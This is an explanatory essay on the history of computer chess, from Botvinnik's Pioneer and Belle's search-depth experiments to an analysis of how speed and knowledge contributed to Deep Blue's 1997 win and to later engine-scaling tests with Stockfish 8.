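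Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer who was world champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963, made the most ambitious attempt to copy a master. He spent the last decades of his life on a program that would think as he did, and his group in Moscow began writing it, under the name Pioneer, in the early 1970s. Pioneer looked for a piece that could attack a target and worked out its path. It then considered the enemy pieces that could block the path in time and the friendly pieces that could help, and ignored moves unrelated to such a plan. The group reported that Pioneer solved several difficult positions, including a famous combination from one of Botvinnik's own games, after examining at most a few hundred positions. But it never played a complete game.

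Shannon thought that a program that recognized typical situations, as masters do, would be much more efficient, but he saw why it would be hard to write. A person can grasp a general idea from one or two examples, while a computer needs an exact definition that covers every exception. Botvinnik knew more about chess than any other programmer, but he had no way to state his knowledge in a form that a program could use. His group was small and had limited access to computers, so its failure doesn't prove that the approach could not work. It does show that someone can have domain knowledge without knowing how to program it, a distinction people often overlook when they argue that AI lacks "knowledge".

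### How full-width search took over

David Slate and Larry Atkin, at Northwestern University, began with selective programs too. Before the 1973 American computer championship they switched to full-width search, because picking plausible moves took time and often went wrong. Their new program, Chess 4.0, won the championship. The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, writes that programmers then almost completely abandoned selective (type B) search. Hsu describes all chess machines after Chess 4.5 as clones of it in one way or another.

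Three other programs led the field over the next fifteen years. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle at Bell Laboratories from circuits designed only to play chess. Robert Hyatt and two colleagues wrote Cray Blitz for Cray supercomputers. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Carl Ebeling built Hitech around custom chips at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Program | Hardware | Positions per second (rough) | Rating |
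|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.5 to 4.9 | general-purpose mainframe | a few thousand on the fastest machine | about 2050 for version 4.9 |
| Belle | special-purpose circuits | 160,000 | above 2200 in the early 1980s |
| Cray Blitz | supercomputer | tens of thousands | above 2200 in the early 1980s |
| Hitech | custom chips | 175,000 | above 2400 in 1988 |

The ratings come from Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, which gives 2200 as the usual threshold for a master and 2500 as the level required of a grandmaster. The ratings are based on few games, so differences of 100 points mean little.

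At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle tied with Chaos, a selective program, and won the playoff. Tony Marsland, in a 1990 history of computer chess, called this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge. A playoff is a very small sample, but the trend over the decade agreed with it. Marsland and Björnsson write that faster search greatly strengthened even simple programs with elementary chess knowledge.

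Hyatt's program began as Blitz, which discarded some moves in every position. According to Marsland, the time this saved often did not justify the risk. On a Cray, the program was fast enough to consider every move and still keep its elaborate evaluation function. This is consistent with the view that computing power sets the pace of progress, since a faster machine made a simpler and more reliable method practical.

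Hitech is evidence for the value of chess knowledge. It was barely faster than Belle, but its circuits could recognize many more patterns on the board without slowing the search, and its rating was about 200 points higher. Part of that difference came from several more years of work on the search, but the added knowledge probably helped too.

The matches of David Levy, an International Master from Scotland, show that ratings can miss weaknesses in a program's play. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet by defeating Chess 4.7 in 1978. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz 4–0, although Hsu considers the two to have been comparable in strength. Levy knew the usual gaps in a computer's understanding of chess and steered for positions that exposed them. In 1989 Deep Thought, an early machine by Hsu's group, beat him 4–0.

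### The algorithms inside "brute force"

Chess programs described as "brute force" considered every legal move, but alpha-beta pruning let them skip most of the positions that follow, so they did not rely on speed alone.

Hsu estimates that alpha-beta pruning made Deep Blue's search up to 40 billion times faster. Deep Blue examined about 40 billion positions for each move. Because pruning can cut the number of positions to roughly its square root, plain minimax could have needed to examine 40 billion times 40 billion positions, or 1.6 × 10^21, to reach the same depth. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, that would have taken about 250,000 years per move. Making up the difference with faster hardware would take 35 doublings in speed, or 70 years at one doubling every two years.

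Hsu's figure is an upper limit, because it assumes the best ordering of moves. But Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, reports that most strong game programs come within a small constant factor of the best case. One way to get a good order is to search one ply deep, then two, then three and so on, each time starting with the move that came out best in the previous round. According to Regan, the search grows about sixfold with each ply when alpha-beta pruning is used alone, so all the earlier rounds together take only about a fifth as much computation as the last one. Programs also store the values of positions they have already examined, as Mac Hack did, so they don't have to search them again.

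Alpha-beta pruning saves more work on faster hardware. A machine that can examine only 10,000 positions per move gains a factor of up to 10,000 from it, while Deep Blue gained a factor of up to 40 billion. The credit therefore cannot be divided between hardware and algorithm in fixed shares.

Quiescence search is the other large saving in computation. When a program reaches its normal depth, it searches captures before scoring the position. The player to move can either accept the position as it stands or make a capture, then the opponent gets the same choice, and this continues until one side runs out of captures or prefers to stop. This prevents the program from counting a queen as won when the opponent is about to take one back. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. Quiescence search made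 the program examine two to four times as many positions, while four more plies usually multiply the number by up to a thousand. It therefore saved a factor of 250 to 500, or eight to nine doublings of computing power.

Shannon's two improvements for type B were playing out captures and selecting plausible moves. The full-width programs adopted the first and rejected the second, so the strongest programs of the 1980s were not pure type A. Playing out captures requires a little knowledge of chess, but any beginner knows that a count of the pieces is unreliable while captures are pending.

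Slate and Atkin also saved time on scoring. If the expected balance was equal but one side was a queen ahead, no adjustment for pawn structure or king safety could make up the difference, so Chess 4.5 skipped the full evaluation. This happens often in a full-width search, which follows bad moves as well as good ones. Hsu estimated that in a 12-ply search, between 60% and 90% of the positions differ from the expected balance by more than a pawn.

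### What an extra ply is worth

Ken Thompson measured the effect of search depth by making Belle play against itself. The versions differed only in how many plies they looked ahead, from three to eight, and each played 20 games against the version one ply shallower. The deeper version scored between 72% and 88% in every match. Regan describes a steady gain of about 200 Elo points per ply, though Thompson's published ratings imply closer to 250.

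Thompson and Condon then ran a larger tournament in which versions that looked four to nine plies ahead each played 20 games against every other version.

| Depth in plies | Rating | Gain from the last ply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1235 | |
| 5 | 1570 | 335 |
| 6 | 1826 | 256 |
| 7 | 2031 | 205 |
| 8 | 2208 | 177 |
| 9 | 2328 | 120 |

If each extra ply takes six times as much computing power, or about 2.6 doublings, Belle's seventh ply added about 80 Elo points per doubling and its ninth only about 46. In data collected by Neil Thompson and colleagues, different programs over sixty years gained about 73 points per doubling. Belle's gains fell below that rate once it searched deeply, which suggests that better programming helped keep the historical rate up.

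The experiment had only 20 games per pairing, so chance alone could move any of these gains by 100 points or so. Every version also had the same evaluation function, so they shared the same gaps in chess knowledge and couldn't exploit them in each other. A match against someone like Levy would have tested those gaps.

In 1990 Berliner, Ebeling and two colleagues published a study that varied both knowledge and search depth. They compared Hitech with a version called Lotech, which used the same search but a much simpler evaluation function, and had both play at several depths. They concluded, as quoted by Regan, that a large enough gap in knowledge "cannot be overcome by small increments in searching depth". They also warned that earlier forecasts had repeatedly overestimated the gain from deeper search, and they did not expect more depth without more knowledge to produce a program of world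 championship level in the foreseeable future.

In the same year, Hsu and his colleagues made the opposite prediction, that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with extensions beyond 30 plies along critical lines, would reach a rating of 3400. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. Regan judges that Deep Blue ended up between the two predictions. Its designers added both speed and knowledge, so its results could not separate the effects of the two.

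The *Dr. Dobb's* article made a forecast from past ratings alone, with no theory of search. The best programs had gained about 40 points a year for twenty years, and the best human players about two. When extended, the two trend lines crossed in 1997 at a rating of about 2820. The article set this result aside because IBM was planning a machine that would examine a billion positions a second, and suggested that a computer might beat the champion in 1994. The simple trend gave the right year. It reflected both faster computers and better programs, whereas the revised forecast considered only the planned increase in speed. The trend's accuracy may have been luck, since a slightly different choice of data would have moved the crossing point by several years.

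Researchers were puzzled that deeper search kept improving chess programs, because this did not happen in other games. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) reasoned that a program could play perfectly with either perfect knowledge of a game or the ability to search to its end. Each additional ply should therefore add less as a program approaches perfect play. They tested this in chess, Othello and checkers with a "noisy oracle", a measure based on perfect knowledge with a controlled amount of error. They concluded that the steady gains in chess were misleading and resulted from features of the game and of the programs.

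Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) report in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that a chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scores roughly 80%, an advantage of about 240 Elo points. In Othello and checkers, the advantage shrinks as both programs search deeper. They argue that diminishing returns were hard to see in chess because programs searching up to nine plies still made so many mistakes.

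Suppose, for illustration, that a program makes a losing mistake on 5% of its moves, which is an average of two in a 40-move game. If a deeper search halves the error rate, the program still averages one losing mistake per game, so an opponent that looks further ahead continues to win most of the games. The program's moves are much better, but its match scores barely improve until mistakes are rare enough for many games to contain none. Programs reached that stage earlier in checkers. In 1992 the world champion Marion Tinsley beat Schaeffer's checkers program Chinook by four wins to two, with the other games drawn. After the match, *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993) concluded that brute force alone would not be enough to defeat human champions in games as complex as checkers.

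### What chess taught AI

In 1965, when the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess, he called chess the drosophila of AI. Geneticists had learned general laws of heredity from drosophila, a fruit fly that breeds quickly and is easy to keep. AI researchers hoped chess would be equally useful, since it was simple enough to program but hard enough that success would reveal something about thinking in general.

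Ensmenger argues that chess, like the fruit fly, narrowed the research done with it, which its advocates did not intend. Fruit flies suited the study of inheritance, so geneticists neglected embryology. Chess suited minimax, which was easy to program, kept working when programmers modified it, and ran better on every new computer. Tournaments and ratings showed steady progress when other branches of AI had little to show. Researchers therefore kept refining minimax, which in Ensmenger's view produced strong programs but almost no new theory of computation or thought.

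Ensmenger also writes that minimax improved linearly with computing power, but this understates how much more it needed to keep improving. In the Belle tournament, each additional ply added 120 to 335 rating points and took about six times as much computing power. Steady rating gains therefore required exponential growth in computer speed, which the industry happened to supply. If hardware had improved slowly, minimax would have looked much less attractive.

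McCarthy also thought that competition had displaced science, and he repeated his comparison of computer chess to racing fruit flies in *Science* after Deep Blue's victory. Some chess programmers agreed. Mikhail Donskoy, who worked on the Soviet program Kaissa, and Schaeffer called it unfortunate in 1989 that computer chess had such a powerful idea so early.

One answer is that the success of brute force was itself a discovery. According to Marsland, AI researchers were slow to accept that search depth could replace knowledge because it contradicted their intuitions. Shannon had suggested something similar in 1950, when he advised programmers to use the computer's speed and accuracy to calculate far more than a person would, rather than copy human thinking. He also wrote that a chess machine would force people either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.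 The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter narrowed it, saying in 1996 that he used to believe chess required thought but now realized that it did not.

Brute force also produced new knowledge about chess. Ken Thompson computed the outcome of every position with a king and queen against a king and rook. Players had believed the rook must stay close to its king, but the results showed that it could often move away safely and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win this ending against Belle within the 50 moves the rules allow. Browne failed, but after much study he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

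Ensmenger shows that chess research was narrow, but not that the neglected approaches would have done better. Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to imitate human reasoning, as did Botvinnik, and none of their programs came close to the strength of the full-width programs. But they had few people and slow machines. *Dr. Dobb's* reports that Simon later defended his failed prediction by saying that he had expected more AI researchers to work on chess. If he was right, progress depended on the number of researchers as well as on computing power.

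Critics have a stronger point when they argue that full-width search transfers poorly to other problems. It needs exact rules, a short list of legal moves and a quick way to score a position. Few problems outside games offer all of these, and not all games do. In his 1990 preface, Ken Thompson wrote that chess had failed as the drosophila of AI and hoped that Go would take its place. A Go player chooses from some 200 moves in a typical position, and nobody had yet found a quick and reliable way to score one.

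## Deep Blue: what changed between the 1996 defeat and the 1997 victory

Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Between the matches, IBM's team roughly doubled the machine's speed and rebuilt its chess knowledge. Because the team changed both at once, and each match lasted only six games, the results give only a rough idea of how much each change helped. But the designers published enough about the two machines to allow an estimate.

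### Deep Thought and the plan to win by speed

The project began as an experiment with speed. In 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu was a graduate student in chip design at Carnegie Mellon University and, by his own account, knew almost nothing about chess. He had read about Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle and wondered how such a machine would play if it ran a thousand times faster. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), he described the team's starting point as "We don't care about intelligence."

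Hsu fitted a version of Belle's move generator onto a single chip, and he and several fellow students built two machines around it, ChipTest and then Deep Thought. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to defeat a grandmaster in a tournament when it beat Bent Larsen. It examined about 700,000 positions a second and scored them with about 120 adjustable parameters. Its designers conceded that the best commercial programs still had better evaluation functions, so its strength came mostly from speed and a good search.

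In October 1989 an experimental version of Deep Thought, which examined more than two million positions a second, lost both games of an exhibition match against Kasparov. Most of the team had by then moved to IBM, where they planned a successor a thousand times faster than Deep Thought. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) wrote that this machine would be strong enough "by virtue of its speed alone" to challenge the champion seriously. They expected other improvements to then let it win, perhaps as early as 1992.

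Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, explained how much speed they thought they needed. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points above Deep Thought's. He had also studied the machine's games, which they guessed could be worth another 200 points to him. At 200 points a ply, closing a gap of 550 points takes about three more plies, and each ply takes about six times as much computing power:

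700,000 × 6 × 6 × 6 ≈ 150 million positions per second.

The planning figure was 200 rating points for a sixfold increase in speed, or about 77 points per doubling, though the paper rounds this up to "close to 100". The 200-point figure came from Belle's games against itself, in which the gains shrank at greater depths. Hsu and his colleagues argued that this tapering had not appeared when faster machines arrived. Murray Campbell, who worked on Deep Blue's evaluation function, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that people had predicted that ratings would level off at 2200, then 2400, then 2500, and had redrawn the curve each time.

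The target of 150 million positions a second was less certain than the calculation suggests. The version that lost to Kasparov searched about three times as fast as the 700,000 positions a second used in the formula, and starting from its speed would put the target above 400 million. The 1995 paper rated Deep Thought 2, an interim machine that searched 3 to 5 million positions a second, only about 200 points below Kasparov. By the same rule, one more ply would have closed that gap, and it would have required 18 to 30 million positions a second.

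### Three layers of search

The 1997 machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chess chips designed by Hsu. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a master processor searched the moves nearest the current position. It sent the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a few plies further and passed the positions they reached to the chips. The chips searched the last few plies and then ran the quiescence search, which plays out captures.

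In a 12-ply search, for example, the master searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. The processors searched four more, bringing the total to about a million, and the chips searched the final four. The chips examined more than 99% of the positions, but software controlled about two thirds of the depth, and the team could change the software at any time.

Each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so 480 of them could in theory have reached about a billion. Deep Blue averaged 126 million in searches that lasted longer than a minute. The often-quoted figure of 200 million was typical of quiet positions, while the speed was nearer 100 million in positions full of captures and threats. Much of the chips' capacity was wasted because alpha-beta pruning uses the result of one line to decide which others to skip, and processors searching many lines at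 once start some that would have been skipped. The team indirectly estimated that the full machine achieved 8% to 12% of the ideal speedup for 480 chips.

Deep Blue also searched some lines much more deeply than others. In three minutes it covered all lines to an average depth of about 12 plies, but it followed forcing lines, in which a player has few reasonable replies, to an estimated depth of up to 40. The team had wanted this since Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to the chess master Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked much further ahead than the machine.

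To decide which lines to extend, the program kept a running credit for each player. A move that was much better than every alternative counted as forced and earned credit for the player who made it. Once a player had more than two plies' worth of credit, the program used the excess to search that line deeper and deducted the same amount from the opponent's credit. If each forced move earned 0.75 of a ply, one or two in a line would change nothing, but a third would bring the total to 2.25, and the program would search one ply deeper. Without the threshold, the program would extend every isolated check or recapture, and the search would never end.

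Most of the rules for earning credit toward a search extension would work in any two-player game, and only a few depend on chess, such as the rule for a pawn about to be promoted. The extensions usually reduced the depth of the full-width search by two plies. At a factor of six per ply, Deep Blue was searching roughly 36 times as many positions as a plain search to the same basic depth, so most of its speed went into looking further along a small number of lines.

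### What Deep Blue knew about chess

The evaluation function added up the values of about 8,000 features that the chip could recognize. Some were simple, such as a particular piece on a particular square. The more complicated ones came from tables, and Campbell and colleagues describe the table for rooks in detail. For each file, or column of the board, the chip looked up a value that depended on five things:

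- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (2 cases)
- how well the opponent blocked or guarded it (4 cases)
- whether the player's own pawn stood on it (2 cases)
- how many rooks the player had there that were not behind the player's own pawns (0, 1 or 2)
- how close the file was to the center (4 cases)

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries for each side, so a single idea about rooks accounts for hundreds of features. The designers sorted all 8,000 features into 38 groups. The total reflects how finely Deep Blue distinguished between positions, but it is much larger than the number of separate chess ideas built into the program.

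In an ordinary chess program, each new evaluation feature takes time to compute and leaves less time for search. Deep Blue's chip took a fixed amount of time to evaluate a position, however many of its features the designers used. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the chip's work on one position. The 1995 paper gave a figure of 2,000 to 3,000 for the design at that time, though part of the difference may come from a different way of counting. Either way, a detailed evaluation needs a lot of computing power, and the custom chips supplied it. After the chips were manufactured, however, the team could not add features and could only change how much weight the chip gave to each existing one.

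Deep Blue had three other stores of knowledge:

- **The opening book** held about 4,000 positions. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin and three other grandmasters chose them by hand, and Deep Blue checked each one overnight. The team prepared lines specifically for Kasparov, but none of them came up in 1997.
- **The extended book** drew on 700,000 grandmaster games. A move earned a bonus of up to half a pawn if strong players had chosen it often, recently and with good results. The program still searched as usual, but it leaned toward the move with the bonus, and if one move's bonus was far larger than the others', it could play that move at once.
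- **The endgame databases** covered every position with five or fewer pieces and some with six. One bit per position recorded whether the side in question would lose.

Grandmasters supplied Deep Blue's opening book directly, a program extracted its extended book from records of human play, and computers calculated its endgame databases from the rules. The last two probably explain little of the change between the matches. The extended book dated from 1991, and Campbell and colleagues say that the databases were not critical in either match. In 1997 only the fourth game came close to needing them, and the chips already had enough endgame knowledge to recognize the draws that could have arisen.

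### The work between the matches

In 1996 the score was 2–2 after four games. Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two games easily. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu wrote afterwards. *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, his slides for a talk about the chip, likewise describes Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches. A player usually meets a tournament opponent only once, but in a match can exploit the same gaps in the machine's knowledge game after game, as Levy did against Cray Blitz.

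Hsu therefore designed the new chip to hold as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible, with speed as the second priority. He thought more software work could have made the whole system two to four times faster, which by the planning figure would have added roughly 80 to 150 points. But the team left the code that coordinated the chips almost untouched and spent nearly all its time on the evaluation function.

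| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second, each chip | 1.6–2 million | 2–2.5 million |
| Positions per second, whole machine | 50–100 million | 100–200 million (average 126 million in long searches) |
| Evaluation features | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Result against Kasparov | lost 4–2 | won 3.5–2.5 |

Many of the new features addressed problems the team had seen in Kasparov's 1996 games or in test games against Benjamin. Before the first match, Benjamin had beaten a 24-chip version, Deep Blue Jr., 2–0, which helped persuade the team to hire him. He now played the machine every day, taking back moves and trying others until he found a position it evaluated incorrectly.

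One change was in how Deep Blue valued rooks. Beginners learn to put a rook on an open file, meaning one without pawns, but usually both sides do this and exchange the rooks, and neither gains much. Benjamin showed the team that it can be better to keep the file closed, line up the pieces behind a pawn and open the file at the best moment. Hsu added a feature to the chip that gave a rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn in front of it could open the file by capturing an enemy pawn. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue massed its pieces on a file that was still closed, and Kasparov had to defend against the threat for most of the game. He resigned in a position he could have drawn.

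The designers set most weights by hand, but they also used two automatic tools. One varied the weights of selected features to find features with no clearly best weight. Such a feature was probably too crude and needed to take more of the position into account. The team therefore redesigned the features for rooks, king safety and the mobility of pieces. The other tool compared the moves the machine rated highest with those that strong players had chosen. The comparison suggested that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low, so the team raised them before the rematch.

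The chip could store king-safety values only up to a maximum. Raising the king-safety weights sometimes made values reach that maximum too soon, so a bad position got the same king-safety score as a terrible one. According to Hsu, this produced some odd play in Deep Blue's loss in the first game of the 1997 match.

Hsu thought the same emphasis on king safety decided the sixth game. Kasparov chose an opening in which Deep Blue had to give up a knight for a pawn to get an attack. Computers usually played such positions badly because they tried to win back material and let the attack fade. Deep Blue was two pawns behind, but its evaluation function rated the attack at about three pawns, so it kept attacking and won quickly. In the interview for the Computer History Museum, Hsu said he believed the 1996 version would have lost from the same position. This is the most direct claim that knowledge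 made the difference, but it is a designer's opinion given eight years later, and nobody has published a test of it.

The team also changed weights between games, so that a weakness Kasparov found in one game would not necessarily be there in the next. The machine itself did not learn from the games during the match.

### How much of the gain came from speed

The Elo formula can convert a match score into a rating difference, which gives a rough estimate of how much Deep Blue improved. In 1996 Deep Blue scored 2 out of 6 against Kasparov, which implies a rating 120 points below his. In 1997 it scored 3.5 out of 6, which implies a rating 58 points above his. If Kasparov was equally strong both times, the machine gained about 180 points.

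Deep Blue's speed roughly doubled, which adds 77 rating points by the planning figure, or close to 100 after the team's rounding. Chess 4.5 gives a more cautious estimate. According to the 1995 paper, it was more than 200 points stronger on a machine ten times faster, and at 200 points a doubling adds 60. Speed explains between 60 and 100 of the 180 points, which leaves 80 to 120 for everything else, including the new features and weights, the opening preparation, and any difference in how well Kasparov played.

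If knowledge did add about 100 points, the team gained in fifteen months the equivalent of about 1.3 doublings of speed at the planning rate, or between two and three years of Moore's law. That gain is still small compared with the uncertainties in Moravec's calculation, in which he used the match to support his estimate of the brain's computing power.

Six games are far too few to confirm this split. With results like these, the average score over six games has a standard error of about 0.15 points per game, or nearly a full point over the match. This corresponds to about 120 rating points in 1996 and 100 in 1997. Together, these give the estimated gain a standard error of about 155 rating points, so the real gain could easily have been close to zero or well over 300.

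We can also estimate how often machines of different strengths would have scored at least 3.5 points in the rematch, assuming that a third of the games are drawn, as in 1996.

| Gain since 1996 | Chance of scoring at least 3.5 out of 6 |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| 77 points (speed alone) | about 27% |
| 180 points | about 61% |

A machine that had gained only speed would have won such a match more than a quarter of the time. A single game can also change the estimated gain a great deal. If Kasparov had drawn the second game instead of resigning, the match would have ended 3–3, the estimated gain would have been 120 points, and speed would have accounted for nearly two thirds of it.

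The 1995 plan also fits both results fairly well without assuming that new knowledge helped. Under that plan, the machine would equal Kasparov at 150 million positions a second. By the same relation between speed and rating, the 1996 version, at about 75 million, should have been 77 rating points below him, and the 1997 version, at 126 million, about 20 points below. The match scores imply 120 below and 58 above, but both differences from the predictions are smaller than the errors expected from chance. Measuring the gain to within about 100 points would have taken around sixty games in each match.

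Less publicized games give better evidence that chess knowledge mattered. Deep Blue Jr. had 24 chips in both years, and each chip was only about 25% faster in 1997. Before the 1996 match, it scored 2.5 points in six games against three grandmasters. Before the 1997 match, it scored 3 points in four games against two others. These samples are also small and the opponents differed, but the improvement came with little extra speed.

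In other tests in 1997, Deep Blue Jr. won more than three points for every one it lost against the grandmasters who worked on the project. Hsu put its performance above 2700, at 20 to 30 million positions a second. The 1996 machine was about three times as fast, and its match score also implies a rating of about 2700. The new design therefore seems to have played about as well at a third of the speed, so at the planning rate, something other than speed added roughly 120 points. This is close to the estimate from the two matches, but both estimates rely on the 1996 score, and Hsu doesn't say how many test games there were.

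The most controlled comparison came from a hardware fault early in 1997 that slowed a single chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, so that it searched about as fast as the best commercial program on a personal computer. The chip played ten games against two of the top commercial programs and won all of them. Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger. Because the speeds were about equal, this advantage must have come from how the chip evaluated and searched positions.

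Hsu warned against reading too much into the result, because the chip repeatedly exploited weaknesses in the commercial programs, and a strong human player would not have made the same mistakes. The chip also used more computing power than the programs did at the same number of positions per second, because it did far more work on each position. An ordinary processor would have had to slow down to do that work. The experiment shows the benefit of better evaluation for a machine that could compute it without losing speed.

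### Brute force or hand-built expertise

Many people have described Deep Blue as a victory for brute force. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, uses it as an example of his thesis that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. Sutton attributes the 1997 win to "massive, deep search" in a passage quoted by Michael Nielsen, a writer on science and computing, in his notes on Sutton's essay. Sutton adds that the researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess were dismayed when a simpler approach worked so much better.

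Sutton is right about how Deep Blue differed from the programs that tried to think like masters. It examined tens of billions of positions per move, while Kasparov considered perhaps a few hundred. He is also right that search supplied strength that the people involved did not have. Benjamin and the other advisers were weaker players than Kasparov, and they presumably taught the machine only a small part of what he knew. Their knowledge beat him because the machine applied it to billions of positions per move. The Deep Blue Jr. results also support Sutton's view. With the full 1997 evaluation but about a fifth of the speed, the machine played at around 2700, a level at which it would have been expected to lose to Kasparov by about 4–2.

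Deep Blue had 8,000 hand-built features, a credit system for forcing lines and a staff of grandmasters, so "simpler" is a poor description of it. Nielsen calls it a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, and gives the rule about rooks behind capturing pawns as an example. Campbell and colleagues say that no single factor explains the win, and that the search capacity, the non-uniform search and the complex evaluation function were all critical. The designers had good reason to emphasize their own work on evaluation, but they had started out believing in speed and changed their minds after losing a match.

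Others go further and treat Deep Blue as an expert system, meaning a program that applies rules collected from specialists. As in an expert system, people supplied nearly all its chess knowledge, one feature at a time, and none of this would have helped with any other problem. But a typical expert system reaches its conclusions by applying the rules, whereas Deep Blue used its features only to score positions at the end of a search. A rule that gives a rook half the value of an open file is too crude to choose a move, but it becomes useful when the machine can check, many plies ahead, whether the file will open and what happens next.

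Some of the knowledge was also new to the specialists, at least as an explicit rule. Hsu wrote that the chip needed knowledge that isn't in chess books, because computers have no common sense and make mistakes that no person would. The team found these mistakes by letting the machine play, then invented features to prevent them. A faster machine with a deeper search would have made different mistakes and needed different features. This knowledge was therefore about computers that search, and the team could get it only by building one.

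Both descriptions also leave out the search algorithm. Programmers, not grandmasters, devised the credit system, and it used much more computing power than a plain search. Deep Blue was fast enough to use it, but on a machine as slow as Belle, searching 36 times as many positions on forcing lines would have left a full-width search of only about six plies, too shallow to be safe.

Hsu said the team found that the effects of speed and knowledge compounded, because a deeper search got more out of each piece of chess knowledge. If so, the division of the 180 points is partly artificial, since doubling the speed may have been worth more with the 1997 features than with those of 1996. Testing this would have taken several hundred games between the old and new chips at two or more speeds. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match without publishing such an experiment. Chess engines on home computers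 later reached its level, and anyone can run such tests on them.

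## Old and new chess engines tested on each other's hardware

The comparison that IBM never published for Deep Blue can be made with chess engines, programs that run on ordinary computers, because many old ones still work. An experimenter can limit a modern engine to the speed of a 1990s computer, or run an old engine on a modern computer, and let the engines play hundreds of games.

### Christiano's two matches

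In July 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for an experiment testing old and new chess engines on each other's hardware. He explained in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that he wanted to know how easily people improve software, because AI systems may one day do much of the research on AI. He chose chess for its long record and consistent ratings, although chess is not very similar to AI research.

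Christiano attributed progress in chess to faster computers, better software, and software that suits faster computers. Programmers test their engines on the machines of their day and keep whatever works on them. A method that takes too long on a slow machine may work well on a fast one, so a new engine's lead over an old one depends on the speed of the hardware they run on.

He therefore proposed two matches. In the slow-down match, the old engine runs on hardware from its own time, and the experimenter slows the new engine until the two are equal. In the speed-up match, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter speeds up the old engine until the two are equal. Suppose the new engine needs 1% of the old hardware in the slow-down match, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern hardware in the speed-up match. Software would then be 100 times more efficient at the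 old level of play and 10,000 times more efficient at the new one. The extra factor of 100 would come from methods that suit fast machines.

Christiano expected the slow-down match to understate progress, because programmers have stopped working on engines for slow machines. He also wanted to exclude opening books, endgame databases and any other knowledge that took more computing power to produce than the old engine's programmers could have used. Otherwise the experiment would count gains from large computers as gains from human ingenuity.

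### Stockfish 8 at 1990s speeds

A contributor to the forum LessWrong who signs as hippke had already run something close to the slow-down match in 2020. He repeated it and described it more fully in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). He used Stockfish 8, released in 2016, before this free, volunteer-developed engine had a neural network.

Hippke started from a speed at which he knew the strength of the engine, Stockfish 8. The volunteer-run Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) rated it at 3302 on a 2.4 GHz home computer with 15 minutes for 40 moves, enough to examine about 17.5 million positions per move. A faster computer can examine that many in about two seconds, so Hippke could play many games quickly. He had Stockfish 8 play a copy of itself with half as much time, then had that copy play another with half of its time, and so on through twelve halvings. Each match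 had 100 games, or 1,000 in the lower half of the series.

| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost over four halvings | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 97 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 403 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 899 | 225 |

Strength fell by only 14 points at the topmost halving and by 335 at the lowest. The individual steps are noisy (a loss of 35 points comes just before one of 108), but the losses clearly tend to grow toward the lower end.

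Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at roughly 80,000 positions per move. In benchmarks Hippke collected, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second, so the Pentium would have needed about 13 seconds per move. Deep Blue examined about 40 billion positions per move, half a million times as many as Stockfish 8 needs. A speedup that large from hardware alone would take 19 doublings, or 38 years at one doubling every two years. The positions are not quite comparable, because Deep Blue's chips did much more work on each one.

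Chess engines on home computers reached Kasparov's level in about 2006. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 could have played at that level on 1997 hardware, so he puts the hardware overhang in chess at ten years at most. His 2020 estimate was about 15 years because he had compared old and new computers by general processor speed instead of by how fast they ran Stockfish.

Ten years may be too low, because the ratings assume 22.5 seconds per move. With about three minutes per move, as in a championship game, the 1995 Pentium would have examined over a million positions, and the table gives a rating of about 3200 for that many. Matches between copies of one engine also tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so the slowed versions were probably stronger than their listed ratings. On the other hand, Hippke played the games on a modern computer with the engine's time limited, not on old computers.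 Stockfish 8 needs recompiling to run on old processors, which also had little memory. Hippke thinks the speeds he assigned to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few. The ratings also come from games between engines, with no human opponents in any version of the experiment.

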